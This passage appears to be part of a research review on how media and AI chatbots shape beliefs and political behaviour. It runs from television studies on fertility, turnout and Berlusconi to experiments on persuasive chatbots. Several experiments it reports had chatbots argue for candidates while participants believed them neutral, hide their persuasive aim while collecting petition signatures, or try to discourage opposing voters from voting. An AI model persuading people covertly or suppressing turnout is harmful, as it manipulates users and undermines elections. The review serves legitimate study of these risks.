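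Globo's signal reached different parts of Brazil in different years, which allowed a before-and-after comparison across 3,475 areas. In the 1980s, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year was about 6% lower where she could receive Globo, roughly the same difference as two more years of schooling made. There was no effect among women under 25, but the fall was 8% for those aged 25 to 34 and 11% for those aged 35 to 44, so women seem to have stopped having children earlier rather than started later. The version La Ferrara and colleagues published in 2012 reaches the same overall conclusion and finds the strongest effect among poorer women.

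Governments handed out broadcasting licences largely as political favours, which makes it less likely that Globo expanded first into places where families were already shrinking. The timing is better evidence. La Ferrara and colleagues lined areas up by the year Globo arrived and found that births declined only afterwards. Globo's presence in neighbouring areas also did not predict births in places without the signal.

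It is harder to show that the stories mattered, and not just the hours spent watching television. Parents in areas with Globo were more likely to name children after the main characters in that year's novelas, so the novelas certainly influenced some viewers. Births fell more among women close in age to the leading characters. The arrival of SBT, a rival network that relied on Mexican and American programmes, had no significant effect, though a second channel may add less viewing than a first. Some of the novelas' influence may also have been deliberate, since several writers opposed the military government and used their plots to promote ideas such as women's independence. But a 6% drop is small compared with the halving of Brazil's birth rate, most of which must have had other causes.

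### Cable television in Indian villages

In *The Power of TV* (2009), Robert Jensen and Emily Oster reported a much faster change. They used a survey of women in 180 places, mostly villages, carried out in each of three years. During that time, 21 villages got cable television. After cable arrived, women found wife-beating acceptable in fewer situations, had more say in household decisions and were less likely to want their next child to be a boy. Fertility also fell. According to *Cable Television Raises Women's Status in India*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Jensen and Oster attribute these changes to programmes that showed villagers how people live in cities and abroad.

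Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reran the analysis and could reproduce most of it from the original data and code. They then found several weak points:

- Cable had no effect on women without any schooling, who made up 54% of the sample.
- One of the six questions about beating was not the one Jensen and Oster described. They reported it as asking about a wife whose family had failed to give the expected jewellery or money. Interviewers had actually asked about a wife who misused household money.
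- That question contributed most to the result. Without it, the effect on attitudes to beating was smaller and only marginally significant.
- When the outcome was whether a woman rejected beating in every situation, cable made no difference.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones also argue that 21 villages are too few to detect small effects reliably. With so few, an estimate has to be large to reach significance, so significant estimates are likely to be exaggerated or false. The result for women without schooling fits poorly with a general theory of norms, because in Brazil the effect was strongest among the less educated. Poorer villagers may have found the urban women on Indian cable too remote, whereas Globo set its novelas in places its viewers recognised. Or the Indian pattern may be noise. The finding about women's autonomy held up better than the one about violence, at least on Jensen and Oster's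 own measure.

### A reality show that reached everyone at once

*16 and Pregnant*, a reality series that MTV launched in the United States in 2009, gave an unflattering picture of teenage pregnancy and early motherhood by following girls through both. In *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, Kearney and Levine estimated that the show reduced teen births by 4.3% over its first 18 months, accounting for 24% of the total decline in that period. Data from searches and tweets suggested that it also increased interest in contraception and abortion.

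MTV aired the series nationwide on the same evening, so there were no places without it to compare. Kearney and Levine instead compared media markets where MTV was already popular with those where it was not. This comparison measures the show's effect only if teen births in the two kinds of market would otherwise have moved in parallel. The economists David Jaeger, Theodore Joyce and Robert Kaestner argued that births would not have done so. When they allowed markets with different ethnic compositions or unemployment rates to follow different trends, the effect disappeared. They also found an apparent effect in years long before the show existed. Their point about unemployment is serious because the series began during a recession that hit some markets much harder than others.

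Kearney and Levine replied that births showed no diverging trends in the years they had studied, 2005 to 2010, and that a spurious effect in an earlier period did not rule out a real break in 2009. Kahn-Lang and Lang (2020) took up the dispute in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Differences-in-Differences*, pointing out that parallel trends before an event are neither necessary nor sufficient for parallel trends after it, and that a test may be too weak to detect a difference. On this view, neither side can settle the matter by looking at earlier years alone. The 4.3% estimate deserves little weight until someone explains why births in markets where MTV was popular would otherwise have followed the same path as births elsewhere.

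Chatbots raise the same difficulty because they also arrive everywhere at once. Researchers are likely to compare places that differ in something measurable beforehand, such as how many residents work with computers, but those places were probably already changing in different ways.

Randomized experiments avoid the problem of trends, and many have now tested the effects of stories. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experimental comparisons from 12 countries, involving 24,380 people who watched or listened to films, series or radio dramas. Their attitudes were about 0.28 standard deviations closer to the story's message than those of people who got no message or an unrelated one, and their behaviour was about 0.21 closer. Dramas made purely to entertain had about as much effect as dramas that governments or charities designed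 to teach. Effects were smaller in natural settings than in laboratories and online.

Stories were not clearly more persuasive than plain messages with the same content, although only 14 comparisons tested this. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that people choose to watch them. Families in India or Brazil, for example, would not have watched an hour of family-planning advice every evening.

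### When a new medium crowds out the news

When a new medium displaces an old one, its content matters less than what people give up for it. Suppose a voter gets ten minutes of local political news a day from a newspaper. If television halves her reading and adds one minute of local political news, her total falls to six minutes. If she can play a radio while she reads, her reading time doesn't change, and three minutes of local political news on the radio would raise her total to thirteen.

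Television reached American counties at different times, partly because of the Second World War and a freeze on new licences from 1948 to 1952. *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006) compared turnout in counties that got it earlier and later. In midterm congressional elections, television reduced turnout by about 2 percentage points per decade, enough to account for half the decline in midterm turnout since the 1950s. The estimated effect in presidential years was smaller and could have been zero.

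We would expect that difference if the cause was lost news. Newspapers and radio covered races for Congress extensively, while television covered national politics and offered little on local contests. As television arrived, newspaper reading and radio listening fell sharply. In a 1952 survey of 1,899 citizens, people in counties with television were less able to name the candidates, especially those for Congress. Gentzkow also reasoned that a station serving many congressional districts could give little time to any one race. Television did reduce turnout more in such areas, and only in years without a presidential election. However, the survey did not show that people in those areas knew less, so this part of the explanation lacks direct evidence.

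In *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2009) followed American daily newspapers from 1869 to 2004 and found that each additional newspaper raised voter turnout by about 0.3 percentage points.

Radio also seems to have increased turnout in elections for governor, according to *Radio's Impact on Public Spending* (Strömberg, 2004). The paper's main finding is that counties with more radio listeners received more federal relief funds in the 1930s, even after controls for poverty and unemployment, apparently because politicians looked after voters who would hear about it. Gentzkow contrasts the turnout result with his own for television. He suggests that radio carried more politics than television, brought more new information to rural areas and took less time from newspapers, whose circulation per head did not drop when radio arrived.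 If he is right, new media have no general effect on turnout, and whether a medium raises or lowers it depends on what that medium carries and what it replaces.

European studies of broadband mostly resemble the television result. In Germany, homes too far from a telephone exchange could not get fast internet over copper wires. Falck, Gold and Heblich used this limit in *E-lections* (2014) and found that broadband lowered turnout. Gavazza, Nardotto and Valletti (2019) found that it also lowered turnout in British local elections, mainly among younger and less educated people. They also found signs that councils then spent less on services for the less educated, the reverse of Strömberg's radio result. In Italy, Campante, Durante and Sobbrio (2018) found that broadband first reduced turnout in national elections, but that the loss later reversed as new political movements learned to organise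 online. An early estimate of displacement may therefore stop holding once politicians adapt to the medium.

The time can also come out of social life. Olken found that Javanese villages with better reception had lower participation in social groups and less trust among neighbours. Yet corruption in a village road project was no higher in these villages, even though residents might have been expected to watch the project less closely.

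### Entertainment with political consequences

Silvio Berlusconi's television network, Mediaset, spread across Italy in the early 1980s with films, quiz shows and soap operas, and broadcast no news of its own until 1991. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), Durante, Pinotti and Tesei compared towns that could receive it before 1985 with towns that got it later. When Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, his party did almost 1 percentage point better in the towns with early access, and the gap lasted for five elections.

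The effect came from the very young and the elderly, who watched the most. People who had grown up with the channels did worse on cognitive tests as adults and took less part in civic life, apparently because television had replaced reading, school work or time with other people. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei argue that this made them more receptive to Berlusconi's populist style. The likelier explanation for older viewers is that they had become attached to his channels and kept watching when the channels began to carry news that favoured him. By 1994 nearly everyone could receive Mediaset, so a study that compared towns by their access in that year would have missed these effects.

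Most East Germans could watch West German television, but those around Dresden, deep in a river valley, could not. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, used formerly secret surveys from the late 1980s and found that people with access were more satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of the regime, although Western governments had assumed that the broadcasts undermined communism. Viewers watched mainly for entertainment, which made life under the dictatorship easier to bear. Applications to leave the country were more common in areas without access.

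The design relies heavily on one region, and Dresden may have differed from the rest of East Germany for reasons unrelated to television. The exit applications are useful evidence because people had more to lose by applying than by answering a survey, but the applications come from the same few districts. Even so, the study is a reason not to predict a medium's political effect from its owners' politics. Bursztyn and Cantoni (2016), in *A Tear in the Iron Curtain*, did find an effect on consumption. After reunification, East Germans who had been able to watch West German television spent more on the types of goods it had advertised, though they did not spend more overall.

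### Years of television and minutes of chat

These effects took a long time to appear. Berlusconi's youngest viewers watched as children and voted as adults. Gentzkow's 2 points accumulated over a decade, or 0.2 points a year. A Brazilian who watched a novela six evenings a week for ten years would have seen more than 3,000 episodes. By contrast, most AI persuasion experiments consist of one conversation lasting a few minutes, followed immediately by questions.

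A short experiment can miss a slow effect. It can also produce an immediate effect that would never accumulate, because the participant was unusually attentive to a single conversation or would have forgotten it within days. The experiments on stories are mildly reassuring about forgetting, since Rahmani and colleagues found effects of similar size immediately and after a delay. But the early and late measurements came from different studies, and researchers may be more willing to pay for a follow-up when they expect a lasting effect.

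Unlike the other rollout studies, the Indian study found changes in the same year that cable arrived. Either attitudes can change much faster than the other cases suggest, or the small number of villages produced a misleading result.

### What a chatbot replaces

The television studies compared a new medium with whatever people had used before. Ash, Galletta and Opocher made the same kind of comparison for a chatbot in *BallotBot*, in an unusually realistic setting, roughly the last three weeks before California's November 2024 election. They recruited 1,463 Californian voters and assigned each to one of three ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control and penalties for theft and drug crimes. Half could consult the official voter guide on screen, and the other half could use BallotBot, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini that drew its answers from that guide.

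Participants then took a short quiz, with the guide or the bot open beside the questions:

| | Voter guide | Effect of BallotBot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, basic questions | 82.1% | −0.9 pp (could be chance) |
| Correct answers, in-depth questions | 75.7% | +13.7 pp |
| Highly certain of a wrong in-depth answer | 24.8% | −13.6 pp |
| Correct answers a week later, without help | 66.2% | −0.3 pp (could be chance) |

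BallotBot helped most with facts buried deep in the guide, and it roughly halved overconfidence. It improved access to information more than it improved learning. Participants pasted a quiz question into the chat in about a third of the exchanges, and a week later, without either source, neither group knew more than the other. BallotBot also made people more curious. Its users spent 20 seconds longer on a question of their own choosing than those with the guide, though they were no more likely to find the answer, and 12% of them looked at another ballot measure, compared with 7% of the guide group.

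After the election, 913 participants reported whether and how they had voted. Turnout was 0.7 points lower in the BallotBot group, with a standard error of 2.3, so the true effect could lie between about −5 and +4 points. Television's effect over a whole decade would fall within that range. Ash and colleagues would have needed more than 9,000 people in the final survey to have a good chance of detecting a 2-point change, and around a million to have the same chance of detecting television's effect over one year.

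The results on vote direction are even less precise. BallotBot users were 1 point more likely to vote yes on the minimum wage and about 9 points more likely to vote yes on each of the other two measures, with standard errors of around 6 points. Ash and colleagues read this as generally indicating a null effect, but a safer reading is that the experiment was too imprecise to show whether there was an effect. The minimum wage measure failed by 51% to 49%, and the experiment could have missed a shift several times that margin.

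People more often use a chatbot in place of a search engine than in place of a voter guide. In randomized trials with 2,858 people, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute had some participants discuss political issues with a chatbot and others research them on the internet. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to about the same extent, regardless of which model the chatbot group used or how the researchers had instructed it. In the Institute's survey of British voters, 13% had asked a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 general election.

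Switching to a chatbot seems harmless, and may even help, for someone who has already decided to look something up. But Gentzkow's viewers stopped reading newspapers that had shown them coverage of local races even when they weren't looking for it. Both chatbot experiments told participants what to find out about, so neither could observe what people no longer come across when they spend an evening with a chatbot instead of the news.

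**Chatbots can also displace the sources they depend on.** The Pew Research Center (2025) followed the browsing of 900 American adults and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits where Google displayed an AI summary, compared with 15% where it did not. Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of question than others, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap. If they explain much of it, publishers lose readers and advertising money. Larreguy and Marshall report that Mexican broadcasters already saw little commercial reason to produce local news. If local papers close as a result of lost revenue, the damage to turnout would spread to people who never use a chatbot, because they would lose the paper too. An experiment that randomizes individuals could not detect that damage.

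### What would reveal a slow change in norms

To test whether chatbots have effects like those in the Brazilian case, researchers would need groups whose chatbot use differed for months or years for some reason other than their own choice. They would need to measure outcomes on subjects the chatbot was not meant to persuade people about. They would also have to ask people what they think *others* do and approve of, since a norm is partly a belief about other people. It would help most to link the outcomes to content, as the comparison between Globo and SBT did. If two chatbots differed in how readily they recommended divorce or moving away from family, for example, and their users drifted in different directions, screen time alone could not explain it.

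Researchers can find such groups because schools and employers introduce chatbots at different times, and governments sometimes block them. Researchers can also pay people to stop using them. Allcott and colleagues did this with Facebook in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. People who left the site spent more time with friends and family, knew less about the news and held less polarized views on policy. Facebook had evidently been supplying news as well as taking up time. Paying people to stop using a chatbot would show which of the two it mainly does.

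There seems to be no direct evidence that everyday chatbot use slowly changes norms. In the closest long experiment, Fang and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who used it more ended up lonelier and socialised less with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may use it more. The experiment also had no control group of people who didn't use the chatbot.

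There is some evidence that chatbots influence the speech of people who are not talking to one. Yakura and colleagues (2024) found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", became more common in recorded talks after its release. Some speakers were probably reading from scripts written with a chatbot's help, and others may have picked the words up from colleagues. This evidence is similar to the naming of Brazilian children after soap opera characters, but the researchers in Brazil also had records of births.

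## How far one conversation with an AI moves a person

Ordinary chatbot use may change people slowly or not at all, but a campaign can also instruct a chatbot to argue for a candidate. Researchers have tested such chatbots in large randomized experiments since 2024. One conversation seems to shift opinion more than one political advertisement does, but in a US presidential race the shift is only a few points, and most of the measured shift in these experiments fades within months.

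### Shifts in candidate preference

For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues asked 2,306 Americans in 2024 to place themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). Participants also chose the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them and wrote why. A chatbot instructed to promote one of the two candidates received these answers and exchanged three rounds of messages with each person. The chat took roughly six minutes, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Participants knew they were talking to an AI, but the researchers told them it was neutral and explained its real purpose only afterwards.

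The team ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and in Massachusetts on a 2024 ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs:

| Setting | Participants | Groups compared | Gap on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential election | 2,306 | Pro-Trump and pro-Harris chatbots | 2.9 |
| Canadian federal election | 1,530 | Pro-Poilievre and pro-Carney chatbots | 10.0 |
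| Polish presidential election | 2,118 | Pro-Nawrocki and pro-Trzaskowski chatbots | 9.9 |
| Ballot measure, people without extreme views | 193 | "Vote yes" and "vote no" chatbots | 22.7 |
| Ballot measure, strong opponents | 99 | "Vote yes" chatbot and a neutral chat | 14.8 |
| Ballot measure, strong supporters | 209 | "Vote no" chatbot and a neutral chat | 5.6 |

The Canadian and Polish gaps are for chatbots with the standard instructions. The participant totals also include people who talked to other versions, such as chatbots that had to avoid facts.

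The election experiments had no neutral group, so they measure the difference between people whom two chatbots pushed in opposite directions. If the two chatbots in the American experiment were equally effective, each moved its group by only about 1.4 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the American result as a 2–3 point rise in support for the favoured candidate, but that figure fits the gap between the groups better than the effect of one chatbot.

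People moved least on the choice they probably knew best. Most Americans had held a view of Trump for years, while few voters anywhere have a settled opinion on psychedelics. NTV's large effect on the vote for a newly founded Russian party fits this pattern. But the experiments also differed in other ways. Half the American conversations were about personality, and these produced a gap of about 2.0 points, compared with about 3.8 for conversations about policy. Even the larger figure is well below the Canadian one, so the topic can't explain most of the difference between the countries. The researchers also used different language models in Canada, which may have contributed.

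A shift of a few points on a scale may not change anyone's vote. In the published peer reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee pointed out that someone who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded little, and asked how many people had switched. Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters* reports that, among people who did not initially support the chatbot's candidate, one in 21 (4.8%) said they would vote for Harris after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot, and one in 35 (2.9%) changed to Trump after talking to the pro-Trump one. Futurism reported these rates as shares of all participants, which would roughly double the number of switchers.

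The two rates resemble persuasion rates because they exclude people who already supported the chatbot's candidate. However, they count everyone who switched to that candidate and ignore those who switched away. The pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of all participants intending to vote for Harris by 2.1 pp, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4 pp. About half the participants had already favoured Harris and two-fifths Trump, so the net rates are nearer 4.2% and 2.3%. Even these may include a few people who would have changed their answer without any persuasion. In Canada and Poland, roughly one participant in ten moved to the chatbot's candidate, according to The Spokesman-Review.

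These results all measure stated intentions. Minutes after participants had heard one side's case, and about two months before polling day, the survey asked them to imagine that the election was that day. Another referee noted that the researchers had not measured behaviour such as turnout or donations. A participant who sincerely chose Harris in September could vote for Trump in November after seeing another hundred campaign messages.

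### Compared with campaign advertisements

Political advertising typically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point, according to Vargiu and Nai. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on the 100-point scale. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* describes this as four times the effect of video advertisements from the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. That comparison is weak because the 3.9 points come from the more effective of the two chatbots, talking to the people with the most room to move towards her, and the figure for advertisements comes from different experiments with different participants.

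A fairer test assigns people from the same pool to a chatbot or an advertisement. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) did this in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, as part of two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In August 2025, some participants watched a 30–60 second video advertisement arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the question with one of four models, and a placebo group watched an unrelated video. The advertisement raised the share who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points. The chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average, and all four did better than the advertisement.

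This is the study's only direct comparison between chatbots and an advertisement. The researchers had planned another, on raising the federal minimum wage to $15, but a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. They instead used an estimate from their own earlier experiment, reweighted to resemble the new participants. The reweighted estimate is 5.9 pp for the advertisement, compared with 13.6 pp for the chatbots. Before reweighting, the advertisement's effect was 9.7 pp, so the size of the chatbots' lead on this issue depends heavily on the adjustment. The researchers did not compare the three newest models, which they tested that November, with any advertisement.

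The chatbots also had far more opportunity to persuade. In a typical conversation the model wrote 614 words, several times as many as a speaker can fit into a minute, yet the immigration video had two-thirds of the chatbots' effect. A campaign could show someone several advertisements in the time one chat takes. The experiment did not test how much a second or third advertisement adds, which partly determines whether a campaign would gain by switching to chatbots.

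In the November experiment, every participant began on the opposite side from the chatbot, so the effects are close to persuasion rates. The average effects across both issues and both directions were 18.7 pp for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 pp for GPT-5, 14.7 pp for Gemini 3 and 11.8 pp for Grok 4, with overlapping margins of error. The estimates for the minimum wage are more precise, and Claude clearly outperformed Grok on that issue, by 16.7 pp to 10.7 pp. The models moved people further towards the Democratic position than towards the Republican one, but different people heard each argument, so opponents of the two policies may have been easier to persuade than supporters. Because newer models have since appeared, the ranking is less useful than the general size of the effects.

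These rates are several times those for Harris and Trump, so applying a figure of 15 or 20 percentage points from a question about tuition fees to a presidential election would be a mistake.

### Compared with skilled human persuaders

A campaign can also send people to argue its case. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with five groups of human persuaders, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

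The expert debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and the researchers gave them a lot of help. The debaters chose which issues everyone would argue, and they later returned for coaching with a tool that showed how far each of their conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect against control | AI's lead |
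|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

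No individual person was reliably more persuasive than the AI. Of the participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, against 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on the group. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as a debater's, so typed chat, where it can write longer messages faster, suits it unusually well. Canvassers normally work face to face, where they can use their voice and see when someone is losing interest. The experiments show that AI is more persuasive than canvassers in typed chats with strangers, which is also the form a mass chatbot campaign would probably take.

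The paper reports these effects in percentage points, but they are average movements on a rating scale. They can't be compared directly with Chen and colleagues' 20.3 percentage points, which is a change in the share of people who support a policy. An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot.

These results seem to contradict Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*. A meta-analysis pools the results of separate studies. This one combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that AI was more persuasive than humans by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% range from −0.05 to 0.09. In other words, it found practically no difference. An older and broader meta-analysis by Huang and Wang reached a similar conclusion about attitudes. It covered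 121 experiments, according to a summary in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*

A difference of zero between AI and humans doesn't mean that AI failed to persuade, since both may have moved people equally. There are also good reasons to expect a different answer from newer experiments:

- Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching in May 2025. Five of their 12 estimates come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model is Claude 3.7.
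- Seven estimates concern a single written message. A model that has to produce one short text can't answer objections, and it gains little from writing faster than a person.
- The studies disagreed with one another much more than chance would explain, so their average describes none of them particularly well.

Improvement in the models probably accounts for some of the change. The earlier experiment by Chen, Kalla, Le and others, one of the seven studies, used conversations in almost the same setting as their later work and found no significant difference between an older Claude model and campaign advertisements. Hölbling and colleagues tried to separate the effects of model, format and topic statistically, and found that interactive chats were much more persuasive than single messages. But the same analysis ranks GPT-3 above GPT-4, which is hard to believe and suggests that 12 estimates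 are too few to separate these effects.

### From opinions to signatures and donations

Campaigns usually need people to do something, so *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could persuade people to sign real British petitions, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the treatment of pigs. Its two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 adults. Participants talked for about seven minutes with a model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that it was trying to persuade them, while a control group discussed a neutral topic. A signature counted only if the participant entered a name and email address on the petition page, agreed to receive messages from the organization behind it and submitted the form.

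In the first experiment, with 8,000 participants in September 2025, the conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, with 9,950 participants in March 2026, the rise was 19.7 points. The researchers had changed the models, some of the petitions and the persuasion strategies in between, so the larger effect doesn't show that newer models are better at getting people to sign.

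The conversation had less effect on donations. Participants in the first experiment could donate part of a bonus of between 50p and £4, and the conversation increased their donations to the organization by an average of 8p. They also did slightly more of a tedious clicking task that earned money for the organization, though that result depended on one petition about child poverty. When participants could later redirect the money they had raised to another charity, those who had heard the case for the organization were 11.3 percentage points more likely to stay with it.

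**Arguing from facts was among the best ways to change opinions, but not to get signatures.** In the first experiment, telling a model to argue from facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other instructions, but the effects on signing were almost the same, at about 12 and 13 percentage points. The second experiment compared eight strategies. Arguing from facts was again among the best for changing opinions, but it raised signing the least, by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points.

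Hackenburg and colleagues also found no correlation between a version's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing (0.05 across 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second). This evidence is weak because there are so few data points. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from about −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The correlations also compare versions of the conversation rather than individuals, so they don't show that the people who changed their minds were different people from those who signed. The results for factual arguments are more convincing because they rest on direct comparisons between large groups.

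The most likely explanation is that the conversations converted some people and mobilized others. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among people who already had. Someone who already wants fewer nuclear weapons has little to learn from another fact about them, but may never have come across this petition. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and it needs repeating. They checked that the pattern did not arise simply because supporters had no room to move up the attitude scale.

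A 19.7 pp rise in petition signatures can't be read as a 19.7 pp swing in votes, because most of the additional signers probably agreed already. A petition also doesn't count opponents. In a two-party race, mobilizing a supporter moves the margin only half as far as converting an opponent. Mobilization also requires supporters who would otherwise stay at home, and in a presidential election, few of the people willing to discuss politics with a chatbot may fit that description.

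In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, candidate preference also changed mostly among people who had opposed the chatbot's candidate, while the stated likelihood of voting rose mostly among those who already supported that candidate. The rise was about 2.4 points out of 100 for Harris supporters and 2.6 for Trump supporters. More than half of each group had already put their chance of voting at 100%, so they had no room to increase it. Among those who were less than certain, the stated likelihood ended up higher with the chatbot that backed their candidate than with the one that backed the opponent, by 5.2 points for Harris supporters and 4.0 points for Trump supporters.

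The American chatbots also had instructions to discourage the other side's supporters from voting, but this had no detectable effect. This is reassuring, though the conversations were short, polite and held on a single occasion.

Voting also takes more effort than signing a petition. The form appeared on screen as soon as the conversation ended, while the memory was fresh, but a voter has to act days or weeks later and may have to travel or queue. Participants in the BallotBot trial were asked after the election whether they had voted, but the trial was too small to detect even a large change in turnout.

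The last contest between AI and expert humans used 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p. Part of the AI's lead came from a donation rate 6 percentage points higher than the canvassers', and the rest came from larger donations. The AI was clearly the better fundraiser here, but giving away part of a £1 bonus from the researchers is very different from making monthly payments out of one's own account.

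### What remains after months

Lin and colleagues surveyed their American participants again more than a month later, and 84% responded. About a third of the effect persisted, according to Vargiu and Nai and most news reports. That figure comes from comparing each person's change right after the chat with the change remaining at follow-up. On average, people who had moved by 10 points were still about 3.4 points from where they had started.

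This measure tracks how long any movement lasts, including movement that the chatbot may not have caused, because the comparison is not randomized. Lin and colleagues reply that only about eight minutes separated the first two measurements, which left little time for anything else to change people's minds. The direct test compares the two groups at follow-up, when the gap in candidate preference was 26% of its original size and no longer distinguishable from zero. On voting intention, people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3.0 percentage points more likely to choose Harris, but there was no remaining difference in support for Trump. A third is therefore a plausible estimate of how much of the effect persists after a month, with a wide margin of error.

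In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much longer follow-up on the British policy issues. Five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants from the contests between AI and human persuaders rated the same proposals again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% range 0.4 to 3.3), or about 14% of the original. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is not clearly different from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected how much they gave.

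If an effect that lost two-thirds of its size in six weeks kept fading at the same rate, it would be far below 1% of its original size after ten months. The British result suggests instead that most of the change fades early and a small part lasts. But that conclusion combines two different experiments, and changes in views on a policy may last longer than changes in views on a candidate, whom the news covers every day.

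The effect of a conversation in the last week of a campaign has to last only a few days to influence the vote, and no experiment here measured how much remains that soon afterward. The 14% figure is more relevant to a conversation in January before a November election.

### Who takes part, and on what terms

Nearly all these participants came from online panels, mainly Prolific, where people earn money by completing surveys. The British studies paid about £12 an hour. Paid participants will usually read what the chatbot writes and stay to the end, while a voter at home can close the window after one message. The studies therefore measured the effects of completed conversations, and researchers in both the petition and debating experiments warn that such conversations may be hard to bring about outside a paid survey.

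Volunteers may also be easier to persuade than people who don't take part. In Canada, trust in AI was the best predictor of how far a person moved, and more trusting participants moved further. In the contests with human persuaders, the AI's lead was significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined. That is some reassurance, although everyone in those subgroups had agreed to take part.

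Participants may also give the answer they think the researcher wants. This is a reasonable worry for ratings collected minutes after a one-sided conversation, but less so for a signature that goes to a real organization with a real email address. An effect that is still detectable months later is also hard to explain this way.

The chatbots had another advantage that a campaign's might not. Lin and colleagues introduced theirs as neutral, and the petition models' aim was hidden from participants. In earlier experiments, labelling a message as AI-generated did not reduce its effect, but naming the campaign behind it might, since Ukrainian viewers who knew that a channel was Russian sometimes moved away from its position.

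Finally, each participant in the American election experiment heard from only one side. During a real campaign, a voter may talk with a pro-Harris chatbot for six minutes and then with a pro-Trump one, and none of these experiments measured the combined effect of two such conversations.

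## What interaction and personalization add

A chatbot differs from a radio station in two ways that could make it more persuasive. It replies to what a person says (interaction), and it can use data about that person, such as age, party or past conversations (personalization). A medium can have either feature without the other:

| | No data about the person | Data about the person |
|---|---|---|
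| Fixed message | Radio broadcast | Letter written for homeowners over 60 |
| Replies | Chatbot talking to a stranger | Chatbot with a profile or memory of its user |

Comparing the two rows would isolate the effect of interaction, and comparing the two columns would isolate the effect of personalization, but in practice the features overlap. Someone who explains her objections to a chatbot gives it information about herself, so it can tailor its answers to her even without a profile. An experiment that adds a profile to a conversation therefore measures only what the profile contributes beyond what the person reveals by talking.

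### The largest experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested interaction and personalization, along with model size, training and instructions, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). Their three experiments collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults and covered 19 language models and 707 political issues. As in the contests with human persuaders, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a persuasive model, and a control group had no such conversation. Participants also explained their initial view in writing. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

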